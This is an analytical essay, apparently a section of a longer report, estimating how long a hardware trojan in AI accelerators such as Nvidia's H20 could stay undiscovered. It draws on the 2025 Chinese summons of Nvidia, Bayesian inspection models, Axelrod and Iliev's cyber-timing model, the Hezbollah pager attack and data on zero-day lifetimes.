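### The H20 summons

The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20. The agency worried that somebody could track the chips and turn them off remotely, according to Fortune (2025).

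The regulator's notice, which TRT World (2025) quotes, gave two grounds: US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. The notice did not describe a circuit, a command or a test on an H20. A Chinese laboratory may have had such evidence, or published some later, but the notice relied on what Americans had said.

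The strength of the accusation was unclear. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) interpreted the notice as a claim that the H20 had a backdoor vulnerability. But CTILS's *Experts* (2025) quotes Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee of China's industry ministry, discussing what would follow "if Nvidia's chips really have backdoor risks". Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law.

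The regulator may have been worried about security, but the timing is also consistent with other motives. CTV News reported that the summons came about two weeks after the US government let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China. A public warning could have steered Chinese buyers toward Huawei or given Beijing something to bargain with.

Nvidia denied the accusation at once. Reber wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post on the company's blog, that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The denial is reasonable evidence about what Nvidia's managers believed, but much weaker evidence against a trojan inserted by a foundry or supplier, because Nvidia might not have known about it.

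### Whether Nvidia can locate its chips

The regulator's remark about American experts probably refers to a debate in Washington about smuggling. Before the summons, Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed.

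Software on the server can track a GPU without a secret circuit. It can verify the GPU's identity with a cryptographic key, and then measure how long messages take to make a round trip between the GPU and a computer at a known location. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a GPU that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can add delay, but can't make the GPU seem closer than it is.

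In December 2025 it emerged that Nvidia had built software, first for its Blackwell chips, that could show which country a chip was in, according to APH Networks' *Nvidia Develops Location Tech for Blackwell Chips*. Three months later the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Nvidia did not comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

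Nvidia largely settled the technical question on November 30, 2026, when it announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the US to verify the identity and location of their GPUs with its Fleet Intelligence software. The software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, roughly 1% of those Nvidia had delivered by October 2025. It estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

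So the regulator had a point about the technology, but that does not show the H20 has a backdoor. Customers know they are running Fleet Intelligence, and its code is open source (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A backdoor would work without the owner's knowledge. The H20 also belongs to the generation before Blackwell.

Future chips may be harder to judge. On December 3, 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The Chip Security Act would accept a mechanism in software, firmware or hardware, or even periodic on-site inspections, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Foster also wants a stricter law under which an advanced GPU would need a license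 to operate. If makers complied with such a law by adding circuits to the die, every inspector would find a remote-control function there and have to work out whether it did anything beyond what the law required.

### Rival states as inspectors

China has a stronger motive to inspect American accelerators than almost anyone else, since it would be an obvious target of a trojan in them. Its laboratories can also get the chips, even the models that the US bars Nvidia from selling there. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* (Tom's Hardware) reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware, or up to 1.5 million GPUs. The GPU count assumes one kilowatt each, but many need more once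 the server and cooling are included, so the number could be well below 1.5 million.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to senators that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports that some of the chips have reached research institutions, including blacklisted universities.

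The exact number of chips hardly matters for finding a fleet-wide trojan, because a laboratory would need years to examine even a few dozen. Having different models to compare may be more useful. The H20 is generally described as an H100 die with some of its cores switched off. If so, an attacker altering only the H20 would need separate masks, and a Chinese laboratory could look for the change by comparing an H20 with a smuggled H100. If the attacker altered both, the trojan would also be in American data centers.

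A rival state is nevertheless an awkward source for the public, because it may hide a true finding or announce a false one.

### What silence proves

Suppose that, before anyone looks, the probability that a chip model contains a fleet-wide trojan is p. If n independent inspections with sensitivity s all find nothing, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

p(1 − s)^n / [p(1 − s)^n + 1 − p]

The table starts from a probability of 1%.

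| Inspections that found nothing | Sensitivity 30% | Sensitivity 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.35% | 0.97% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 0.91% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.37% |

Three good inspections cut the probability by about two thirds, but three poor ones hardly change it. At 1% sensitivity, matching the three good inspections would take 107. Routine teardowns of accelerators probably fit the right-hand column or do worse, since their sensitivity to a small trojan may be less than 1%.

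Even good inspections are of limited use if they all miss the same trojans. Suppose no inspector can detect 30% of possible trojans, and each inspection has a 30% chance of detecting any of the rest. Three inspections that find nothing then lower the probability of a trojan from 1% to 0.54%, and more inspections can't lower it below 0.30%.

#### Supermicro

The Supermicro audit's chance of finding an implant depends mostly on how many boards had one, which Bloomberg's story left open. Suppose the auditors tested 30 boards chosen at random and would have noticed an implant on 90% of the boards that had one. If 5% of the boards were altered, the audit had a 75% chance of catching at least one. If one board in a thousand was altered, the chance was under 3%. A clean audit is therefore good evidence against a widespread attack but not against a narrowly targeted one.

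No altered board has surfaced, which is stronger evidence against Bloomberg's story. Schneier argued that if someone had put malicious chips on large numbers of motherboards, a photograph would already have appeared. If Bloomberg was right about some 30 companies, and each had a 10% chance of leaking a board or a photograph in the years since, the chance that none did is 0.9^30, or about 4%. The absence of a leak would then lower the probability that Bloomberg was right from 50% to about 4%.

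The weak point in this argument is its assumption that each company's silence is independent evidence. If a single secret investigation had silenced all the companies, their silence would count as one observation instead of 30, and the probability would fall only to 47%. But a company bound by such secrecy would normally decline to comment, whereas Apple sent Congress a detailed denial. Bloomberg's claims about Apple and Amazon are therefore probably wrong, although a small operation against other targets is harder to rule out.

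All of this provides little evidence about silicon trojans. If the implants had existed, someone could have found them by inspecting a board carefully, but finding no implants on a board is not evidence about the circuits inside its chips.

#### The H20 and other Nvidia chips

If a state inspects chips and reports nothing, its laboratories may have found nothing, or they may have found something and kept it secret. Suppose ten Chinese laboratories each have a 30% chance of finding a trojan in an Nvidia chip if there is one. At least one laboratory would then find it 97% of the time. But if Beijing publishes only one finding in five, the public would hear about only 19% of such trojans. Continued silence would then lower a 1% probability that the chip has a trojan to just 0.81%.

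Those laboratories are implausibly good at finding trojans in a chip as large as the H100. If each had a sensitivity of 1%, together they would find the trojan 10% of the time, and the probability of a trojan would still be 0.98% if they reported nothing.

### What an accusation proves

Beijing issued a notice about the H20, so this case needs a separate calculation from the one for a silent government. The calculation again assumes ten good laboratories, and it assumes that a government with no finding to publish makes a baseless accusation 5% of the time. If the government never reveals its evidence, an accusation raises the probability of a trojan from 1% to 4.5%. If it would publish proof for nine out of ten genuine accusations, an accusation without proof raises the probability only to 1.2%.

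The H20 notice is probably closer to the second figure. A government may have good reasons to protect its methods, but one with a laboratory finding would have had less need to cite American politicians in its notice. All of these inputs are guesses, and the accusation would be even weaker evidence if the laboratories were less capable.

False alarms also make later warnings less convincing. If the government made baseless accusations 20% of the time, the 4.5% would fall to 1.8%. That would help a real attacker, because owners would have less reason to act on a true accusation.

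Proof that other owners could check for themselves, as Pentium owners did with Nicely's division, would be far more persuasive than any of these accusations. Suppose a Chinese laboratory published a command that shut down an H20 running clean software, and other owners confirmed that it worked. If a mistaken or faked demonstration had a one-in-10,000 chance of passing their tests, the probability of a hidden function would rise from 1% to about 95%.

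## How many years of secrecy an attacker needs

An attacker who puts a trojan in an accelerator must keep it secret until it has done its job. A spy can start work as soon as customers install the first chips, but a saboteur may have to wait years for a crisis. Israel detonated the pagers it had sold to Hezbollah earlier than planned when discovery seemed close.

### From final design to scrap

The table gives a plausible timetable for one accelerator model. The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate that a chip lasts 3 to 6 years. The other figures are round assumptions.

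| Stage | Years after the design is final | Who could notice a trojan |
|---|---|---|
| The foundry makes masks and first samples | 0 to 0.5 | Engineers at the designer and the foundry |
| The maker tests the samples and starts volume production | 0.5 to 1 | The same engineers and a few early customers |
| The maker delivers the chips | 1 to 4 | Anyone who can buy, borrow or operate one |
| Owners retire the last chips | 7 to 10 | The same people, plus buyers of used chips |

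If each chip works for five years, the number in use grows until year 4, stays level until year 6 and falls to zero in year 9. A saboteur who wants to hit the whole fleet must therefore keep the trojan secret for at least three years after the first deliveries, and then has about two years to use it. If chips last only three years, owners start retiring the first ones just as the last ones arrive.

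The useful period may be shorter still, because operators tend to move their most important work to newer chips. An attacker who wants lasting access would need to insert a trojan in each new chip model, and would risk getting caught each time. A trojan in a reused circuit block could last several generations without being inserted again, but inspectors would also have more time and more chips to examine.

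### Spying and sabotage

A spy collects information every year that the trojan stays secret, and keeps the first four years' worth even if someone discovers the trojan in the fifth. A saboteur who is saving the trojan for a crisis gets nothing from it if someone discovers it before the crisis comes.

Suppose the spy and the saboteur both face a discovery rate of 0.2 a year for five years. The spy can expect (1 − exp(−0.2 × 5)) / 0.2, or about 3.2 years, of undetected collection. If the crisis comes at the end of the fifth year, the saboteur's trojan has only a 37% chance of still being secret.

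But the rates would seldom be equal, because using a trojan creates evidence. With a rate of 0.5 for the active spy and 0.1 for the dormant saboteur, the spy could expect to collect data for 1.8 years, and the saboteur's chance would rise to 61%.

### When to use a secret capability

Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), modeled this choice for an attacker who knows a secret way into a rival's computers. Each year the attacker sees how much is at stake and decides whether to use the capability now or save it. The value of the capability is

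V = Pr(s ≥ T)·(G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T))·wPV

The letters have these meanings, some of which differ from their meanings in earlier formulas:

- V is the expected value of the capability, including its future uses.
- s is this year's stakes. The attacker knows them, but knows only the probabilities for later years.
- T is the threshold, the lowest stakes at which the attacker will use the capability.
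- Pr(s ≥ T) is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year.
- G(T) is the average gain from a use, given that threshold.
- w is the discount factor. At 0.9, a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain today.
- S is stealth, the chance that the capability is still usable a year later if the attacker uses it now.
- P is persistence, the chance that it is still usable a year later if the attacker leaves it alone.

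The first half of the equation covers years in which the attacker uses the capability, and the second half covers years of waiting. Solving for V gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T)·G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T)·w·(P − S)]

In Axelrod and Iliev's main example, a roll of a die sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6. Take a persistence of 0.9, a stealth of 0.45 and a discount factor of 0.9. With a threshold of 3, the attacker acts on four of the six rolls, so Pr(s ≥ T) is 2/3, and the average gain is (3 + 4 + 5 + 6) / 4, or 4.5. The value is then

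V = (2/3 × 4.5) / [1 − 0.81 + 2/3 × 0.9 × 0.45] = 3 / 0.46 = 6.52

A threshold of 2 gives 6.32 and a threshold of 4 gives 6.37, so 3 is best.

#### Why falling persistence favors early use

Using the capability now gains the attacker s but reduces the capability's chance of surviving the year from P to S. The expected loss is w(P − S)V, and the attacker should act whenever the stakes s exceed it. In the example the loss is 0.9 × 0.45 × 6.52, or 2.64, so the attacker should act for stakes of 3 but not 2.

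The next table applies this rule to more of Axelrod and Iliev's results. Stealth is always half of persistence.

| Persistence | Best threshold | Value | Expected cost of using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.66 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 2, barely ahead of 1 | 4.52 | 1.02 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 6.52 | 2.64 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 7.69 | 3.46 |

An attacker who will probably lose the capability anyway gives up little by using it. At a persistence of 0.1, even the lowest stakes justify an attack.

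High stealth also favors early use, because the attacker can expect to use the capability again. Rare but very large stakes favor waiting. When Axelrod and Iliev change the six payoffs in the same example to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best policy is to wait for a 16 or a 32. The attacker then acts in one year out of three on average, instead of two out of three.

The historical evidence for the model is mixed. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, relied on four flaws unknown to the software makers. Axelrod and Iliev infer that its persistence was low, which would explain why its creators used it quickly. It went undetected for 17 months. But in 2010 China cut off exports of rare-earth materials to Japan over a detained trawler captain. This capability had high persistence and low stealth, and other countries began developing their own supplies after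 China used it. The model implies that China should have waited for something more important.

#### Losses, and stakes that change over time

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that Axelrod and Iliev define the stakes too loosely and leave out what an attacker loses when somebody discovers the attack. They also point out that next year's stakes usually depend on this year's, whereas a die has no memory. Their own model chooses a date, τ, instead of a threshold:

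V(τ) = P^τ·w^τ·G(τ) + Σ w^t·[E[G(t)]·S^(t−τ) + E[L(t)]·(1 − S^(t−τ))]

The sum runs over every period t after τ. G(t) is the gain in period t, L(t) is the loss (a negative number) if the target has found out, and E is the expected value. If gains and losses are constant or shrink steadily, the best choice is to attack immediately or never, because waiting won't bring a better opportunity. If gains rise and fall unpredictably, waiting can be the better choice.

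The formula multiplies only the first gain by the chance that the capability survives until τ, so it wrongly counts later gains in full even if the capability is already gone. If gains and losses are constant, the answer is still "now or never" after correcting this.

The loss term matters a great deal for accelerators. A foundry caught altering its customers' chips could lose most of its business, so its managers might do best never to attack. A foreign state that had recruited a few of the foundry's employees would lose much less.

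### The radios and pagers in Lebanon

On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia and political party, exploded in Lebanon and Syria. Hundreds of its radios exploded the next day. *How Hezbollah was fooled into purchasing explosive pagers* (The Times of Israel) cites a Reuters toll of 39 dead and more than 3,400 wounded. *How Israel assassinated the Hezbollah operative who uncovered the pager plot* (Cregor, 2026) cites a later estimate of at least 59 dead and roughly 4,500 injured. Former Israeli agents have described how the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, hid explosives in the devices and sold them to Hezbollah through front companies.

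The explosives posed a timing problem similar to that of a silicon trojan. Many identical devices carried the same hidden change, and the buyer had good reason to look for it.

#### How long they stayed hidden

The radios began arriving in Lebanon in 2015, according to a Washington Post account in Stars and Stripes (2024). Israel used them to listen to Hezbollah's communications for nine years while keeping the option of blowing up the radios. Hezbollah bought about 15,000 of them, according to The Times of Israel's *NYT account reveals why Israel feared Hezbollah pager operation was compromised*.

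The pagers had a much shorter life. The first 500 arrived a few weeks before the Gaza war began in October 2023, the Mossad's chief, David Barnea, said in a speech that Naharnet's *Israel spy chief says pager bombs 'turned the tables' on Hezbollah* describes. Hezbollah began handing out its main order of 5,000 in February 2024. The pagers therefore stayed hidden for about a year from the first delivery, and for seven months in wide use. (Two of Reuters' sources dated the first deliveries to 2022, which would make it about two years.)

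#### What the inspections missed

Hezbollah checked the pagers as part of a routine search of its equipment. According to Arab News' *Hezbollah handed out pagers hours before blasts* (2024), members carried some through airports to see whether they would set off alarms, and none did. Israeli officials believe that Hezbollah also took some apart and may have X-rayed them. A security source told Reuters that the group had caught earlier Israeli attempts to tamper with its telephones and ventilation units, so carelessness alone does not explain why its inspectors missed the tampering in the pagers.

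Hezbollah did notice that the pagers' batteries ran down faster than expected, but wasn't greatly alarmed. Battery experts later told Reuters that the battery pack stored only a fraction of the energy expected for its weight. Hezbollah could have discovered this discrepancy without a clean pager for comparison. Similarly, checking a result against a rule of arithmetic can expose an error even when every GPU gives the same wrong answer.

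#### Why Israel acted in September

Yoav Gallant, Israel's defense minister at the time, described the events in an interview that the military censor held back until September 2026. In the first week of August 2024, Israel learned that a Hezbollah member suspected the pagers, and killed him. Testing equipment then arrived in Lebanon, and Israel destroyed it. The Jerusalem Post's *Censorship of Mossad Hezbollah pager mission lifted, new details revealed* says the equipment included a special X-ray machine from Iran. Israel then learned that somebody was already examining some pagers. Cregor quotes Gallant as saying the choice was "either you activate or it's exposed within a short time."

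In a similar account in December 2024, The New York Times reported that Israel learned on September 11 that some devices had gone to Iran for inspection, and that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu met security chiefs on September 16 to decide whether to "use it or lose it". According to Ynet's *Iran was set to scan Hezbollah pagers*, Netanyahu later said that Hezbollah had sent three pagers to Iran and that he had brought the attack forward by several weeks. L'Orient Today's *Eliminating Nasrallah 'broke the Axis of Resistance,' says Benjamin Netanyahu* (2025) reports that the original plan was to act a month later.

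The accounts differ on some details, such as whether the dead technician had suspected the radios (the Times) or the pagers (Gallant). All of them rely heavily on Israeli officials, who had reasons to defend their decisions. But Netanyahu had fired Gallant and the two disagreed about much of the campaign, so their agreement that the inspections forced the timing is fairly strong evidence.

In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, persistence had collapsed. Officials who expect to lose a capability within days should use it even if the moment is poor, as Gallant thought it was. He said the radios were meant to be the main strike but most were still in warehouses when they exploded, according to Ynet's *New details reveal how Israel protected Hezbollah pager operation after suspicions emerged* (2026).

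Barnea defended the earlier decision to wait. JNS reports that Hezbollah had ten times as many pagers and twice as many radios in September 2024 as at the start of the war. If the gain was proportional to the number of devices, waiting made sense as long as the chance of staying secret for the year was above 10% for the pagers and 50% for the radios. An attacker with a trojan in a new accelerator would have a similar reason to wait while customers installed more of the chips.

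#### What use revealed

The pagers' stealth was close to zero. Many failed to explode, and Hezbollah found the explosive when it opened them, according to an analyst who had spoken to its members (Fortune, 2024). LBCI reported that Turkish authorities later seized more rigged pagers after a tip from Hezbollah.

After the pager attack, Hezbollah immediately began searching all its equipment more closely, and one of Reuters' sources said the group believed Israel had set off the radios because it feared they would be found next. If someone exposed a trojan in one accelerator, owners would want to examine other chips from the same foundry or designer. An attacker with trojans in several models could lose them all, and might decide to use the rest right away.

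### How long software flaws stay secret

There is much more data on software than on hardware. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), written for RAND, an American research institute, Ablon studied 207 exploits, or pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw. The flaws were zero-days, meaning the public did not know about them when a private research group found them between 2002 and 2016.

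The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. A quarter became public within about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon also found that outsiders discovered and disclosed 5.7% of the group's secret flaws in a typical year.

These figures seem to conflict because they measure different things. At a constant rate, a mean life of 6.9 years implies that 13.5% of flaws would die in a year, while a loss of 5.7% a year implies a mean life of 17 years.

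Ablon measured the 6.9 years from each flaw's private discovery until it became public. The calculation included flaws that were still secret when the data ended, which avoids the selection effect that makes the known lifetimes of hidden chip functions misleading. A flaw's life could also end without anyone rediscovering it, because some software makers accidentally removed flaws when they upgraded their code, according to the Benton Institute's *Malware Attacks Used by US Government Retain Potency for Many Years*.

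Ablon got the 5.7% by dividing the 14 years into one-year intervals, finding the share of the stockpile that had died by the end of each, and taking the median. The group kept adding new flaws, so some had been in the stockpile for only a few weeks when Ablon counted. Because the figure is a median, a few years with many deaths would hardly change it. It also varies with the length of the interval, from 0.87% over 90 days to 40% over the whole 14 years.

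Both figures are imperfect estimates of how long flaws stay secret. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, notes that the collection was small and possibly unusual, and that RAND measured how often flaws became public rather than how often rival spies found them in secret. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that an executive at Exodus, which supplies zero-days to governments, thought the average life was closer to one year. The RAND data also end in 2016, long before AI models became good at finding flaws.

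### AI and the speed of discovery

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (April 2026) reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

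More people also seem to be finding the same flaws. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a maintainer of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. Tarreau said the kernel's security list received two or three reports a week around 2024 and perhaps ten a week in 2025, when the extra reports were mostly worthless AI output. In early 2026 it received five to ten a day, most of them correct. The maintainers had also begun to see duplicate reports every day, which he said had never happened before.

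When researchers use AI to find bugs, several of them often find the same one on the same day, according to new Linux kernel documentation reported by Slashdot. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that bugs found with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", Tom's Hardware reports. For flaws of this kind, RAND's 5.7% annual rediscovery rate is surely far too low now.

Many other flaws remain hard to find. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) had AI models search a December 2025 version of Windows. In its main experiment, the models found only 58 of the 228 flaws that Microsoft fixed over the next nine months. Across both of its experiments, they also found 146 flaws that still worked after those nine months of fixes. The models and the other finders therefore often found different flaws in the same code. An attacker may lose a flaw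 within days if AI can find it easily, but a harder one could still last for years.

Axelrod and Iliev predicted that attackers would use flaws sooner if more effort went into finding them. More searching lowers a flaw's persistence, which is the chance that it will still work later if it isn't used now. When persistence is lower, attackers do best to use the flaw at lower stakes instead of waiting for a more important occasion.

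#### Why chips are different

An AI model can copy a program, run it thousands of times and see whether it crashes. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) explains that AI developers concentrate on memory flaws partly because such flaws are easy to confirm this way. Models that only read code are much worse at detecting flaws.

There is no such shortcut for finding a trojan inserted at the foundry. The chip gives correct results while the trojan is dormant, and an AI model can't analyze the circuits until an inspector has imaged the die, which would take years at the speed of the Bochum test.

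Hardware trojans also differ from software vulnerabilities in how they can be repaired. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, a survey from November 2026, found that in a sample of 1,417 advisories the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016. A patch can't remove a trojan's circuits, so unless software can block the trojan, the attacker keeps some access until the owner replaces the chips.

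AI could shorten a trojan's life where the evidence is already digital, such as in design code and operators' logs. Otherwise, it has probably shortened the life of software flaws much more than that of foundry trojans. That may make hardware more attractive to a state that wants to keep a means of attack in reserve for a crisis.

### A worked estimate for accelerators

The table below uses the survival formula to calculate the chance that a fleet-wide trojan stays undiscovered for five years after the first deliveries. The four discovery rates are invented, because nobody publishes the numbers needed to measure them. The last column shows one set of assumptions that would produce each rate.

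| Inspector | Discoveries per year | Assumptions that give this rate |
|---|---|---|
| Teardown firms | 0.0045 | Five teardowns a year, a 0.1% chance of noticing the trojan, and 90% of finds passed on |
| Academics | 0.01 | One serious examination every five years, with 5% sensitivity |
| Governments | 0.05 | One serious examination every two years, with 10% sensitivity |
| Failure analysts | 0.025 | Two single-machine errors a year, with the earlier assumptions about tracing them |

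The rates add up to 0.0895 a year, so the chance that the trojan survives five years is

exp(−0.0895 × 5) = 64%

If there is also a 30% chance that the trojan lies in a shared blind spot, the chance that it stays secret is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.64, or about 75%.

These rates imply a mean life of about 11 years for a trojan outside the blind spot, compared with 6.9 years for RAND's software flaws. A longer life seems reasonable because chips take much longer to inspect, but the 11-year estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of several. With RAND's mean life and no blind spot, the chance that a trojan stays secret for five years would be 48%.

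#### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the 75% estimate and varies one input at a time. Each discovery rate is divided or multiplied by ten, and the blind spot ranges from 0% to 90%.

| Input | Five-year survival at the low value | Five-year survival at the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Teardown firms | 76% | 67% |
| Academics | 77% | 59% |
| Governments | 86% | 35% |
| Failure analysts | 80% | 45% |
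| Shared blind spot | 64% | 96% |

Government inspection matters most here, partly because its assumed rate was already the largest. The formula uses only the total rate, so an extra 0.1 a year has the same effect whichever source it comes from. It is therefore useful to compare how plausibly each source could add that much.

Teardown firms probably couldn't, because at 0.1% sensitivity they would need more than 100 extra teardowns of one model every year, far more than clients would pay for, judging by the Huawei case. Academics would need far more microscope time than the Bochum team had.

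A government could supply the extra 0.1 by paying for one more serious examination a year at 10% sensitivity. Several states have the money and the motive, but even the US government publishes very little about its laboratories' work, which makes the most important input one of the hardest to estimate.

The rate at which failure analysis finds the trojan depends mostly on the attacker. If the trojan never disturbs anything, the earlier estimate of 0.003 a year applies, and the chance that it stays secret for five years rises to 80%. If it causes ten single-machine errors a year, the rate is 0.125 and that chance falls to 57%. The experience of ByteDance and Meta supports only the first step in the 0.125 estimate, tracing an error to a machine.

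The blind spot matters more as inspection improves. If governments found trojans at ten times the assumed rate, a trojan's chance of staying undiscovered for five years would be 7% with no blind spot and 35% with a 30% blind spot.

Leaks are missing from these estimates. At the rate of 2% a year from the earlier leak example, the 75% would fall to 68%.

#### Waiting for a crisis

The chance that a trojan stays secret until the attack also depends on the attack's date. With the original rates and a 30% blind spot, a trojan has an 84% chance of staying undiscovered for three years after the first deliveries, when the maker has delivered the whole fleet. The chance falls to 64% for eight years, when the last chips retire after five years of use.

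The same rates give a yearly persistence of about 0.91 if there is no blind spot, close to the 0.9 in Axelrod and Iliev's example. If a spy's activity raises the failure-analysis rate to 0.125, the yearly stealth is about 0.83, and the spy's best threshold is 2 on the six-point scale of stakes. A saboteur whose attack would almost certainly expose the trojan, with a stealth of 0.05, should wait until the stakes reach 4. However, Axelrod and Iliev's model has no retirement date. In the last year of a chip's life, the attacker gains nothing by waiting and should use the trojan whatever the stakes.

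A saboteur also needs the crisis to come in time. If a crisis has a 10% chance of starting each year, the chance that one starts within five years is about 40%. The chance that one does so while the trojan is still secret is about 34%, so at these rates inspection lowers the saboteur's chance by only a few percentage points. With government inspection at ten times the assumed rate, the 34% falls to about 22%.
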